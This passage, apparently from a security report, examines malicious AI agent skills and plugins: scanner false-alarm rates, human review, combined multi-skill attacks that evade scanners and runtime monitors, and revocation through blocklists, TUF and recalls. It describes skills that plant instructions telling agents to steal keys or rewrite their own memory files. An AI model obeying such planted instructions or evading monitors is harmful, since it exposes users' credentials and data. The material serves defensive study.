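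Trail of Bits concludes that better scanners "will help at the margins" and that organizations shouldn't leave the decision to one. Scanning is still useful as one layer of review, because most published attacks are much cruder than these test skills. Campaigns also often reuse the same text dozens of times, so one new rule can remove a whole batch. Chen and colleagues report that their pattern scanner handles more than 100 skills a second, compared with about one a second for a language model. They propose sending the model only the 2% or so of skills that look suspicious, which would cut its workload about fiftyfold. However, this would miss attacks that leave no pattern, since the model would never read those skills.

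Wang and colleagues provide evidence for both positions. They used another scanner, with people reviewing its alarms, and found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills that the existing security checks in three registries had missed.

### Why most alarms can be false

Precision on a benchmark says little about precision in a registry, because about half of the benchmark's skills are malicious and very few of the registry's are. Suppose a registry holds 50,000 skills, of which 100 are malicious. A scanner with 90% recall that wrongly flags 5% of harmless skills will catch 90 of the malicious ones. It will also flag 5% of the other 49,900, or 2,495. The share of correct alarms is:

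90 ÷ (90 + 2,495) ≈ 3.5%

On a benchmark with equal numbers of malicious and harmless skills, about 95% of the same scanner's alarms would be correct. For half of its alarms on the registry to be correct, the scanner could wrongly flag only about 0.18% of harmless skills.

The rates from MalSkillBench give these results for the same imaginary registry:

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught, of 100 | Harmless skills flagged | Correct alarms |
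|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full | 98 | About 11,700 | 0.8% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 87 | About 7,700 | 1.1% |
| Snyk | 29 | About 1,000 | 2.7% |
| VirusTotal | 22 | About 50 | 30% |

These estimates may be too pessimistic. The harmless skills in MalSkillBench are very popular, and they may do more than the average skill and so trigger more alarms. MalSkills wrongly flagged 5% of the popular skills in its own test. At that rate, its later scan of 150,108 skills from seven registries would have produced about 7,500 false alarms, but it raised only 620 alarms in total. The researchers confirmed 400 of those (65%) by hand. The number of malicious skills the scan missed is unknown.

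Checking alarms with a second scanner can also help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, it would confirm 81 of the 90 malicious skills and only about 125 of the 2,495 harmless ones. About 39% of the remaining alarms would be correct, but the two scanners together would miss 19 malicious skills instead of 10. In practice the gain would be smaller, because scanners tend to wrongly flag the same harmless skills.

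Two small audits by Workloft, which runs its own group of agents, illustrate the false alarms scanners can raise. *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete* (Churchill, 2026) describes running SkillSpector without its language model. Almost all of the 15 flagged skills were official plugins from the makers of tools Workloft used every day.

In November, Alfred and Bob (2026) reported a larger scan of 107 skills, plugins and groups of settings in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*. The scan produced 276 alerts of high or critical severity, and they read every one. Seven were accurate, including four about old skills that read a password file directly, but none pointed to anything malicious. The other 269 (97.5%) were false. Some came from documentation, and others from skills that quoted an attack to warn the agent about it. The scanner also flagged Workloft's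 own security hooks because they contained the patterns they were meant to block.

The same scanner stopped nine of ten malicious skills that Alfred and Bob had planted. Workloft now runs it every night and raises an alert only for findings that nobody has reviewed. People therefore don't have to reread the same 269 false alarms, but a changed file needs to count as new.

### Approval by a person

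Someone has to decide what to do about the alarms. A careful reviewer reads the instruction file, the scripts and any linked pages, and checks who published the component and whether it needs everything it tries to access. Any approval should cover one exact version, pinned so that agents load the same files the reviewer read.

The reviewer should also read the raw file, since a formatted web page may leave out text that the agent receives. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026), which accompanies an analysis of 35,878 skills, describes attackers exploiting this. A reviewer who searches only for hidden text would miss a more reliable attack, in which the whole skill serves as a disguise. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, 89.7% of these attacks passed the trial run, compared with 62.5% of those with hidden text.

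Expert reviewers can tell real threats from false alarms well, but it takes effort. Two researchers read each of the 620 skills that MalSkills flagged, and a third, with seven years of experience, settled their disagreements. Before deciding, they often had to examine another program that the skill would download. Gandhi and colleagues had three analysts check 59 reported flaws in popular skills, and the analysts confirmed 53. Neither study measured how many attacks a person would miss without a scanner's help, because the reviewers saw only cases that a program had already flagged.

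A curated catalogue lets many users rely on a few reviewers. Trail of Bits publishes one, and Anthropic lets organizations manage the plugins available to their users. If a company considers 200 skills a year instead of opening a registry of 50,000 to everyone, a scanner with a 5% false-positive rate would raise about ten false alarms. One person could examine all ten and read the other 190 skills too.

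The catalogue is only as reliable as its reviewers, and employees may bypass it if approval takes weeks. Acceptance into a popular collection can also make a bad skill seem more credible. This happened with AIR's test skill, which was accepted after an ordinary review that Hoppe traced on GitHub.

### Harm that appears only in combination

Components that pass review separately can still cause harm together. Zhu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Stealth Apart, Harm Together*, studied attacks that divide the harm among several skills. In one example, three skills help a doctor review prescriptions. The first gives less prominence to medicines the patient recently stopped taking. The second lowers the severity rating of any interaction with those medicines, and the third leaves low-priority warnings out of the summary. Each change has a plausible reason, but together they remove a warning about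 a dangerous interaction.

The researchers used language models to build such attacks from real ClawHub skills and kept 213 cases, averaging 3.25 skills each. They tested these cases on three agents with eight models. The attacks succeeded 89.4% of the time on average, and 76.5% with Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant model. In the three-skill cases, restoring any one skill to its original form reduced the success rate to between 13% and 18%.

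Scanners that examined one skill at a time approved 87–94% of the altered skills, compared with 91–97% of the originals. Scanners that examined all the skills in a case together did little better, approving 82–83% of the altered sets. Four monitors that watched the agent as it worked missed between 82.5% and 91.8% of the attacks.

These rates don't predict what users will encounter. Zhu and colleagues call them a stress test, and they chose the cases because the attacks had worked. Each altered skill also had to pass a scanner before it entered the collection, so high approval rates are less surprising. The attacker also needs to control at least two skills on the same machine. This is easier than it sounds, because a plugin can install a whole set of skills from one publisher with a single approval.

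Skills written without malicious intent can also be dangerous in combination. Gandhi and colleagues describe a backup skill that copies the user's keys into a shared folder and a troubleshooting skill, by another author, that uploads recent files from that folder. An attacker who plants instructions on a web page could get an agent to run one after the other. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) describes a similar attack in which the attacker only has to choose public skills that are harmless on their own and give the agent a suitable task.

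Such accidents seem to be rare among well-known skills. Gandhi and colleagues examined 1,587 skills from the 75 most popular GitHub repositories containing skills, and found two dangerous combinations, compared with 53 confirmed flaws in single skills. Their scanner traces how skills pass data to one another through files, settings and calls. On a benchmark of 1,325 sets of skills, it had 98.7% precision and 99.6% recall. The benchmark contains non-malicious skills that interact badly, so these scores may not apply to the deliberate attacks that Zhu and colleagues built, where each step is a small change of emphasis.

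Zhu and colleagues tried a defence against attacks that combine several skills. They asked a model to summarize what each skill does, work out what the skills would do together and imagine a situation in which the result would be harmful. This lowered the approval rate by more than 30 percentage points for attacks in which the skills work as a chain, but by less for attacks in which they contribute separate pieces.

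A registry of 50,000 skills can't check every combination, since there are about 1.25 billion pairs alone. The client is in a better position because it only has to check the skills one user has installed. Forty skills form 780 pairs, and adding another skill creates only 40 more. Groups of three are harder to check because 40 skills form 9,880 of them, so a scanner has to concentrate on skills that share data.

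### Reviewing every update

A review covers a component as it was on that day. The Next Web reported that AIR's test skill had passed Cisco's and NVIDIA's scanners. The skill became harmful afterwards, when AIR changed a web page. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* covers the skills.sh campaign, in which the attackers also added the harmful part later.

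Reviewers should therefore examine every update before agents load it. They can save time by reading only the differences from the approved version and looking first for new commands, web addresses and permissions. They should check even small changes, because a single added line made postmark-mcp steal users' emails. Linked pages and remote servers can change without any update, so reviewers have to replace the link with a saved copy, block the connection or recheck the content periodically.

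A project can require a second person to approve each release. Someone who stole one maintainer's account could then no longer publish alone, and the second person may also catch an honest maintainer's mistakes. If two reviewers each missed 30% of attacks, both would miss 9% if their mistakes were independent, but 30% if they overlooked the same things. The second person also needs the time and confidence to refuse. Lasse Collin, the overworked maintainer of XZ Utils, let some of the attacker's changes through.

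These checks take time that volunteers and many companies don't have. Suppose a company approves 200 components, each of which changes once a month, and a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each update. With these invented figures, review would take 600 hours a year. A second approver would raise the total to 1,200 hours, about two-thirds of a full-time job, and urgent security fixes would have to wait for both people. If the company kept only the 50 components it used most, the two reviewers would need 300 hours a year between them.

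## Revocation: withdrawing a component that is already installed

People sometimes discover what a component does only after thousands of users have installed it. Registries usually respond by taking down the listing, which protects future users but leaves the installed copies running.

### Five ways to withdraw trust

Suppose researchers find that the travel skill has been copying passport scans to an outside server. Revoking it could mean any of five things.

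| Act | Who can do it | How the news reaches a machine | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the listing | The registry or the publisher | It doesn't | Installed copies, and copies on other sites |
| Blocking new installs | The registry, the client's maker or an employer | The client's download fails | Installed copies |
| Disabling installed copies | The client's maker, an employer or the user | The client fetches a list or an update, or the user reads a warning | Anything the skill has changed or stolen |
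| Withdrawing the publisher's key | Whoever vouched for the key | The client fetches a new list of trusted keys | Files the client accepted earlier |
| Cancelling credentials | The account's owner or the service that issued them | The service refuses the old credential, so the machine needs no news | Whatever a thief did before then |

After finding five malicious skills, the registry SkillHub removed them from its search results, blocked downloads and command-line installs, and showed a warning page for each one. Users who returned to the page would learn what was wrong, but those who had already installed a skill still had to search their own folders and delete the files.

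Removing a listing doesn't stop the publisher from posting another. ClawHub took down a fake version of its own command-line tool on 3 February 2026, but Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reported that a variant with a slightly different name was still active and had nearly 100 installs.

Trivy, the security scanner that hackerbot-claw attacked in February, had a similar problem in March. According to Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise*, Trivy's makers deleted a malicious container image (a package of everything a program needs to run) on 19 March. Three days later, someone uploaded two more malicious versions. Deleting those stopped further downloads from Docker Hub, Docker's public registry, but the attackers evidently still had a way to publish.

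Stolen credentials can also spread an attack to other projects. Trend Micro describes a campaign in which attackers compromised KICS, a tool for finding security mistakes in cloud settings, and then used stolen npm tokens to hijack the command-line version of the password manager Bitwarden. Deleting every compromised copy of KICS would not have invalidated those tokens.

### How a warning reaches the machine

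Code registries often let a publisher "yank" a faulty version. On PyPI, the installer skips a yanked version unless the user requests that exact version. The files stay available because deleting them can break other people's software. In 2016 a programmer removed left-pad, an 11-line package, from npm, and thousands of projects that depended on it could no longer build. Yanking is too weak for malware. Pinning a version protects users from harmful new releases, but anyone who has pinned the bad version will still get it after it is yanked.

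An advisory database lists bad versions in a form that programs can read. Zenity Labs reports that OSV, a free database started by Google, published an entry for each of the skills.sh attacker's two PyPI packages on the day the package appeared. PyPI still recorded downloads of both until 26 July, 13 days after the first entry, though some may have come from researchers or automatic copying services. An entry helps only if somebody runs a program that checks installed components against the database. That check is harder for skills, because the skill format doesn't require a version number.

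A blocklist works without the user's help if the client fetches it regularly and acts on it. Firefox downloads Mozilla's list of blocked extensions about once a day, and Google can disable a malicious extension in Chrome. VS Code automatically uninstalls extensions that Microsoft has classed as malicious. In each case, one company makes the client and controls the list. But skills run on more than 70 platforms, so a skill blocked by one company may still work in another company's product.

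Certificate authorities can revoke a certificate, for example after someone steals its private key. Clients check for revocation by downloading a list or by asking about a single certificate. Many clients accept the certificate if they get no answer, because otherwise a fault at the authority could stop everyone's work. An attacker who can block the answer can therefore get these clients to accept a revoked certificate. Sigstore's short-lived certificates largely avoid this problem.

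Withdrawing a signing key also means deciding what to do with older releases signed with it. If a thief copied a maintainer's key in June, a reliable record of signing times lets users keep a release signed in May and reject one signed in July.

### The Update Framework

The Update Framework, or TUF, is an open design for distributing software updates safely even after someone has stolen some of the keys. It divides authority among four main roles:

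- **Root** decides which keys the other roles may use. Its own keys should be offline.
- **Targets** lists the trusted files and their hashes. It can delegate part of this work, so a registry could let a publisher vouch for that publisher's own skills and no others.
- **Snapshot** records which versions of these lists belong together, so an attacker can't combine an old list with a new one.
- **Timestamp** regularly confirms which snapshot is the latest. A program does this automatically, so its key has to be online, but a thief with only this key could do little damage.

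The role that delegated authority to a publisher's key can withdraw that key by signing a new list that omits it. Clients that fetch the new list then reject files that depend on the old key.

Each role can also require signatures from several keys. Suppose five people each hold a root key, and each key has a 2% chance of being stolen in a year. If one key were enough to sign, the chance that a thief could do so would be about 10%. If three were needed, it would be:

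10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.00008

If five people each hold a key, and each key has a 2% chance of being stolen, the chance that at least three are stolen is about 1 in 13,000. The 2% is an invented figure, and the calculation assumes that the thefts are independent, which they wouldn't be if all five people kept their keys in the same safe. Requiring three signatures also slows down emergency changes.

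An attacker who can't forge a list may still be able to withhold a new one. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending the client an old but genuine list on which the malicious skill is still trusted. TUF's *Security* therefore recommends that trust expire unless somebody renews it. If the timestamp is valid for one day, the attacker can still block the update, but the client will detect a problem within a day. Clients also reject lists older than the ones they have already received.

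Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these regular renewals "by far the most controversial part of TUF", because they address a fairly narrow threat. A missed renewal can also disable software when there is no attacker. In May 2019, Mozilla let a certificate expire, and Firefox disabled nearly all of its users' extensions.

TUF delivers revocations securely but does not specify what a client should do with files already on disk. A client would need its own rule, such as refusing to load any skill that is no longer on the trusted list.

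### What agent products and registries offer

Claude Code can replace an installed plugin with a corrected version, but not always automatically. According to Anthropic's documentation, automatic updates are on by default for most of its official marketplaces and off for third-party ones. Trent described a broader default in connection with Plugin4Shell. Even with automatic updates on, a running session keeps the old version until the user reloads its plugins.

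A small oversight by the maintainer can also keep a fix from reaching users. Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace* explains that if a plugin has a version number, users receive an update only when that number changes. A maintainer who removes malicious code but forgets to change the number would leave existing users with the malicious copy.

Anthropic also offers some ways to withdraw a plugin. A marketplace's owner can mark a plugin as removed so that existing users "migrate automatically". A user who removes a marketplace also uninstalls every plugin that came from it. Claude Code checks marketplace names every time it loads them, and stops loading a third-party marketplace if Anthropic has since reserved its name. This check can disable a marketplace remotely, though Anthropic designed it to prevent impersonation.

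Companies have more control over their employees' agents. When the owner of an Anthropic Team or Enterprise plan adds or removes a plugin, the change reaches members' computers the next time they start Claude Code. According to GitHub (2026), Copilot also fetches a company's list of approved marketplaces automatically, so an administrator doesn't have to visit each machine.

Public registries mostly control what people can find and download. Security Affairs' *MoltBot Skills exploited to distribute 400+ malware packages in days* reported in early 2026 that most of the malicious skills on ClawHub were still online after researchers had notified the registry, and that its maintainer had admitted it could not be secured. By 5 February, however, ClawHub had deleted most of the malicious skills that Snyk had found. Koi records the signs of malicious ClawHub skills in its database, Clawdex, but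 users benefit only if they or their agents check it.

Remote MCP servers are easier to cut off in one respect. Their code runs on the operator's computers, so the hosting company can shut a server down for everybody at once. If the company refuses, each client or employer has to block the server's address separately.

### Recalling XZ Utils

Debian replaced XZ 5.6.1 by publishing the older 5.4.5 code as version 5.6.1+really5.4.5-1. Its package manager normally installs the highest version number available, so computers that already had 5.6.1 would have ignored a package numbered 5.4.5. The package manager treats the new number as higher than 5.6.1, so anyone who ran a normal update received the safe library.

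Replacing the library removed the backdoor but couldn't undo anything an attacker might have done through it. Users who had exposed a backdoored login service to the internet therefore had the same reason as Debian to reinstall their machines.

GitHub disabled the XZ repository, which made the project's history harder for investigators to examine. It also suspended Jia Tan's account and, for a few days, Lasse Collin's, although Collin was one of the victims.

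The normal Debian update didn't reach container images, because an image is a fixed copy. People also build new images on top of old ones. On 12 August 2025, more than 16 months after the discovery, Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (2025) reported that 12 Debian images on Docker Hub still contained the backdoor. Binarly also found other images built on those 12, bringing the total to more than 35. Four of the images built on the original 12 were still the latest version under their label.

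The true number is probably higher. Docker Hub has nearly 12 million repositories but no index for finding every image built on a particular base. Binarly made a list of likely repositories by hand, looked only at images built directly on the 12 base images, and didn't check images based on Fedora or openSUSE.

Binarly asked Debian's maintainers to remove the images, but the maintainers left them online, reasoning that users should be using current ones. Each image poses little danger, because an attacker would need the secret key and network access to a container running the login service, which most containers don't run. Still, keeping a backdoored image available for ordinary download has little benefit. Docker handled the Trivy images better by keeping their contents in quarantine, where investigators could study them and nobody could install them by accident.

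### Skills that stay after a takedown

Vercel and GitHub responded unusually fast to the July 2026 campaign on skills.sh, removing the reported skills, listings and repositories within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs. But this didn't delete the copies already on users' machines, which users had to find and remove themselves. Zenity Labs also warned that the instructions might survive in other repositories and catalogues. Those instructions sent agents to a server on the attacker's web domain, which neither Vercel nor GitHub could shut down.

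TrojanPony was harder to remove because its files had spread to many accounts. The original account had disappeared by 26 November, but AIR still counted 487 affected public repositories that day, most of them forks. Deleting a public GitHub repository doesn't delete its forks. According to Zahn, skills.sh still listed the fake ponytail skill on 29 November, with an install command and three security checks marked as passed.

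Deleting the developer's 20 hijacked repositories would have destroyed legitimate work, so someone had to remove the malicious changes from each one and cancel the stolen token. ThreatRoundup also reports that the attacker's newest control server still had a working address on 26 November, so anyone who had deleted only the skill could still have had a trojan receiving commands from that server. AIR advised people who had installed one of the fakes to reinstall Windows and replace every credential from a clean device. A clean device matters because a trojan that is still running can steal the new passwords too.

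### Why deleting a skill may not be enough

A skill may be only a page of text, which anyone can paste into another skill or a project's instruction file. A blocklist of hashes would miss a copy with one changed comma. A client could look for similar text instead, but it would sometimes block skills that quote an attack to warn against it, as Workloft's scanner did.

**Altered memory and settings.** Many agents keep notes about their user and their work from one session to the next. *34 Malicious Skills and What They're Actually Doing* (2026), a blog post, describes a skill that posed as a community add-on and told agents to change their own memory and identity files and start posting regularly. Deleting the skill's folder would leave those changes in place. The user would also have to restore those files from an earlier copy, or read through them and remove any sentences that don't belong.

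A removed component can be reinstalled through other plugins, shared settings or leftover code. In Claude Code, installing a plugin also installs the plugins it depends on, and these remain after the user uninstalls the first plugin unless the user runs a separate clean-up command. A shared project file may also list a plugin as enabled for everyone on the project, so a colleague may reinstall it in good faith. A malicious skill could leave behind a hook or a scheduled job that downloads the skill again.

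**Delegated access.** Closing the main agent may not stop a subagent or scheduled task running elsewhere with its own access. Removing an MCP server from the client doesn't necessarily cancel a token the server holds for the user's mailbox. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a malicious skill can act through the agent's own logged-in sessions. A user who removes a malicious travel skill should therefore also sign out of the airline, mailbox and payment service on all devices, and withdraw any access granted to other programs.

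A client could simplify much of this by recording which files, settings and memory entries each component changed and what access it received. The client would have to keep that record where the agent can't edit it, or a malicious component could instruct the agent to erase it.

### What a slow recall costs

Suppose 10,000 machines install a malicious skill on the same day, and researchers discover it 20 days later. By then the machines have been exposed for a total of 200,000 machine-days.

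If every client checks a blocklist once a day, each machine waits half a day on average before disabling the skill. That adds 5,000 machine-days. If users have to remove the skill by hand, and half of the remaining copies disappear every 30 days, the average wait is much longer:

30 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 43 days

| | Before discovery | After discovery | Total machine-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily blocklist check | 200,000 | 5,000 | 205,000 |
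| Removal by hand | 200,000 | About 433,000 | About 633,000 |

All these inputs are invented. The 30-day half-life may be too optimistic over long periods, because people who miss the first warnings may never hear of the problem. Even with that half-life, 1,250 machines would still have the skill after 90 days.

Discovering the skill in 10 days instead of 20 would reduce the total by about half for clients with a blocklist, but by only about 16% where users remove skills by hand. Checking the blocklist every hour instead of every day would reduce the total by less than 5,000 machine-days. The calculation therefore suggests that a registry should first build a way to disable installed copies, then work on faster detection.

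Machine-days are a poor measure of damage if the skill steals everything when it first runs. In that case, all 10,000 users may have lost their passwords before anyone noticed, and quickly cancelling credentials would help them more than a blocklist. Cancelling them can be a lot of work, since the stealer in the skills.sh campaign looked for keys and settings in 127 places on a Mac or Linux computer.

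### Limiting the damage before a recall

Because a recall always comes late, it helps to limit what components can steal. A travel skill could use a separate browser profile, a mailbox that receives only bookings and a payment card with a 500-euro limit. Anthropic's documentation shows how a company can forbid Claude Code to read files that contain secrets and prevent employees from turning off permission checks.

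A rule for the agent's own tools may not restrict a separate program that a skill starts. Restricting that program requires isolation by the operating system, for example in a container or virtual machine without access to the user's other files. Isolation also makes cleanup easier, because the user can delete the whole environment and start again. But it doesn't protect whatever the user puts inside, such as a payment card for booking trips.

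Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. If someone steals a 90-day token at a random moment, it will work for another 45 days on average, compared with 30 minutes for a one-hour token. This helps only after the malicious component is gone, since malware still on the machine can steal each new token.

Tokens that never expire can remain dangerous long after their owners have forgotten them. Binarly's *Containers Don't Keep Secrets* (2026) found two such GitHub tokens in public container images belonging to the open-source projects Apache Doris and Apache Impala. In another project, a token with administrator access to 45 repositories had been in the public release files since January 2025.

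### Reporting duties in the European Union

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must also report severe security incidents, such as a break-in that lets someone put malicious code into a release. The maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the flaw or incident and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix for an exploited flaw, or within a month of the fuller notice for an incident. Reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

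The maker must also tell affected users about the problem and, where necessary, explain how they can protect themselves. This could speed up removal, the slowest part of many recalls, because users who don't know about a problem have no reason to remove the component.

The Act applies mainly to commercial products. The maker of a paid coding agent would probably have to report a compromised release, but a hobbyist who publishes a free travel skill would not. Organizations that support open-source software used commercially have lighter duties. The Act defines software as computer code, so it is unclear whether a skill made up only of plain-language instructions would count as software.

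The reporting deadlines start when the maker becomes aware of the problem, so they don't shorten the delay before that. In the skills.sh campaign, the companies acted on the report in less than 12 hours, but the skills had been harmful for three weeks before that.

While the law was still a draft, dozens of security specialists objected that governments would collect reports of unfixed flaws, which spies might steal or misuse. The final Act lets authorities delay sharing a report in some cases, but ENISA's reporting system is still an attractive target.

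### Who should control the off-switch

A blocklist that can disable a component on every machine gives its owner considerable power. A company could use its blocklist against a competitor, or a government could order the company to disable a privacy tool. Honest mistakes can also affect many people. In February 2025, Microsoft removed two VS Code themes with about 9 million installs between them after researchers reported suspicious code, and VS Code disabled the installed copies. Microsoft later decided that the themes were not malicious, restored them and apologized to their author.

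An attacker who took over the list could also use it to prepare another attack, for example by switching off the hooks that stop an agent from leaking secrets.

These risks are real, but a client's maker already has much of this power. Anthropic could disable any plugin by releasing a new version of Claude Code, and an attacker who could forge such a release could do far worse than block components. A blocklist that can only stop components from loading is less dangerous than the client's update system. A single list shared by all 70 or more platforms would be a greater concern, because no company currently has that much control over skills.

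Several rules could make a blocklist harder to misuse. The list's owner could require signatures from more than one person, publish every entry with a reason, and let publishers appeal. Registries could handle disputes over names or quality by removing a listing, and reserve remote disabling for malware. Users could also be allowed to override a block on their own machines, but the agent should not be, because a malicious skill could then tell the agent to override the block.

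Requiring several signatures could delay an urgent recall. One solution is to let a single person suspend a component for 72 hours, after which the block ends unless a second person confirms it. Mistakenly suspending a skill on 10,000 machines would lose 30,000 machine-days of use. In the example above, a working blocklist avoided about 428,000 machine-days of exposure compared with removal by hand. On those figures, the list's owner could make 14 mistaken suspensions for every correct one and still prevent more machine-days of exposure than the machine-days of use lost. Losing a travel skill for a day is also usually less serious than having a skill that steals from the user installed for a day. This reasoning doesn't hold for a component that protects the user, so suspending a security hook should require the second signature from the start.
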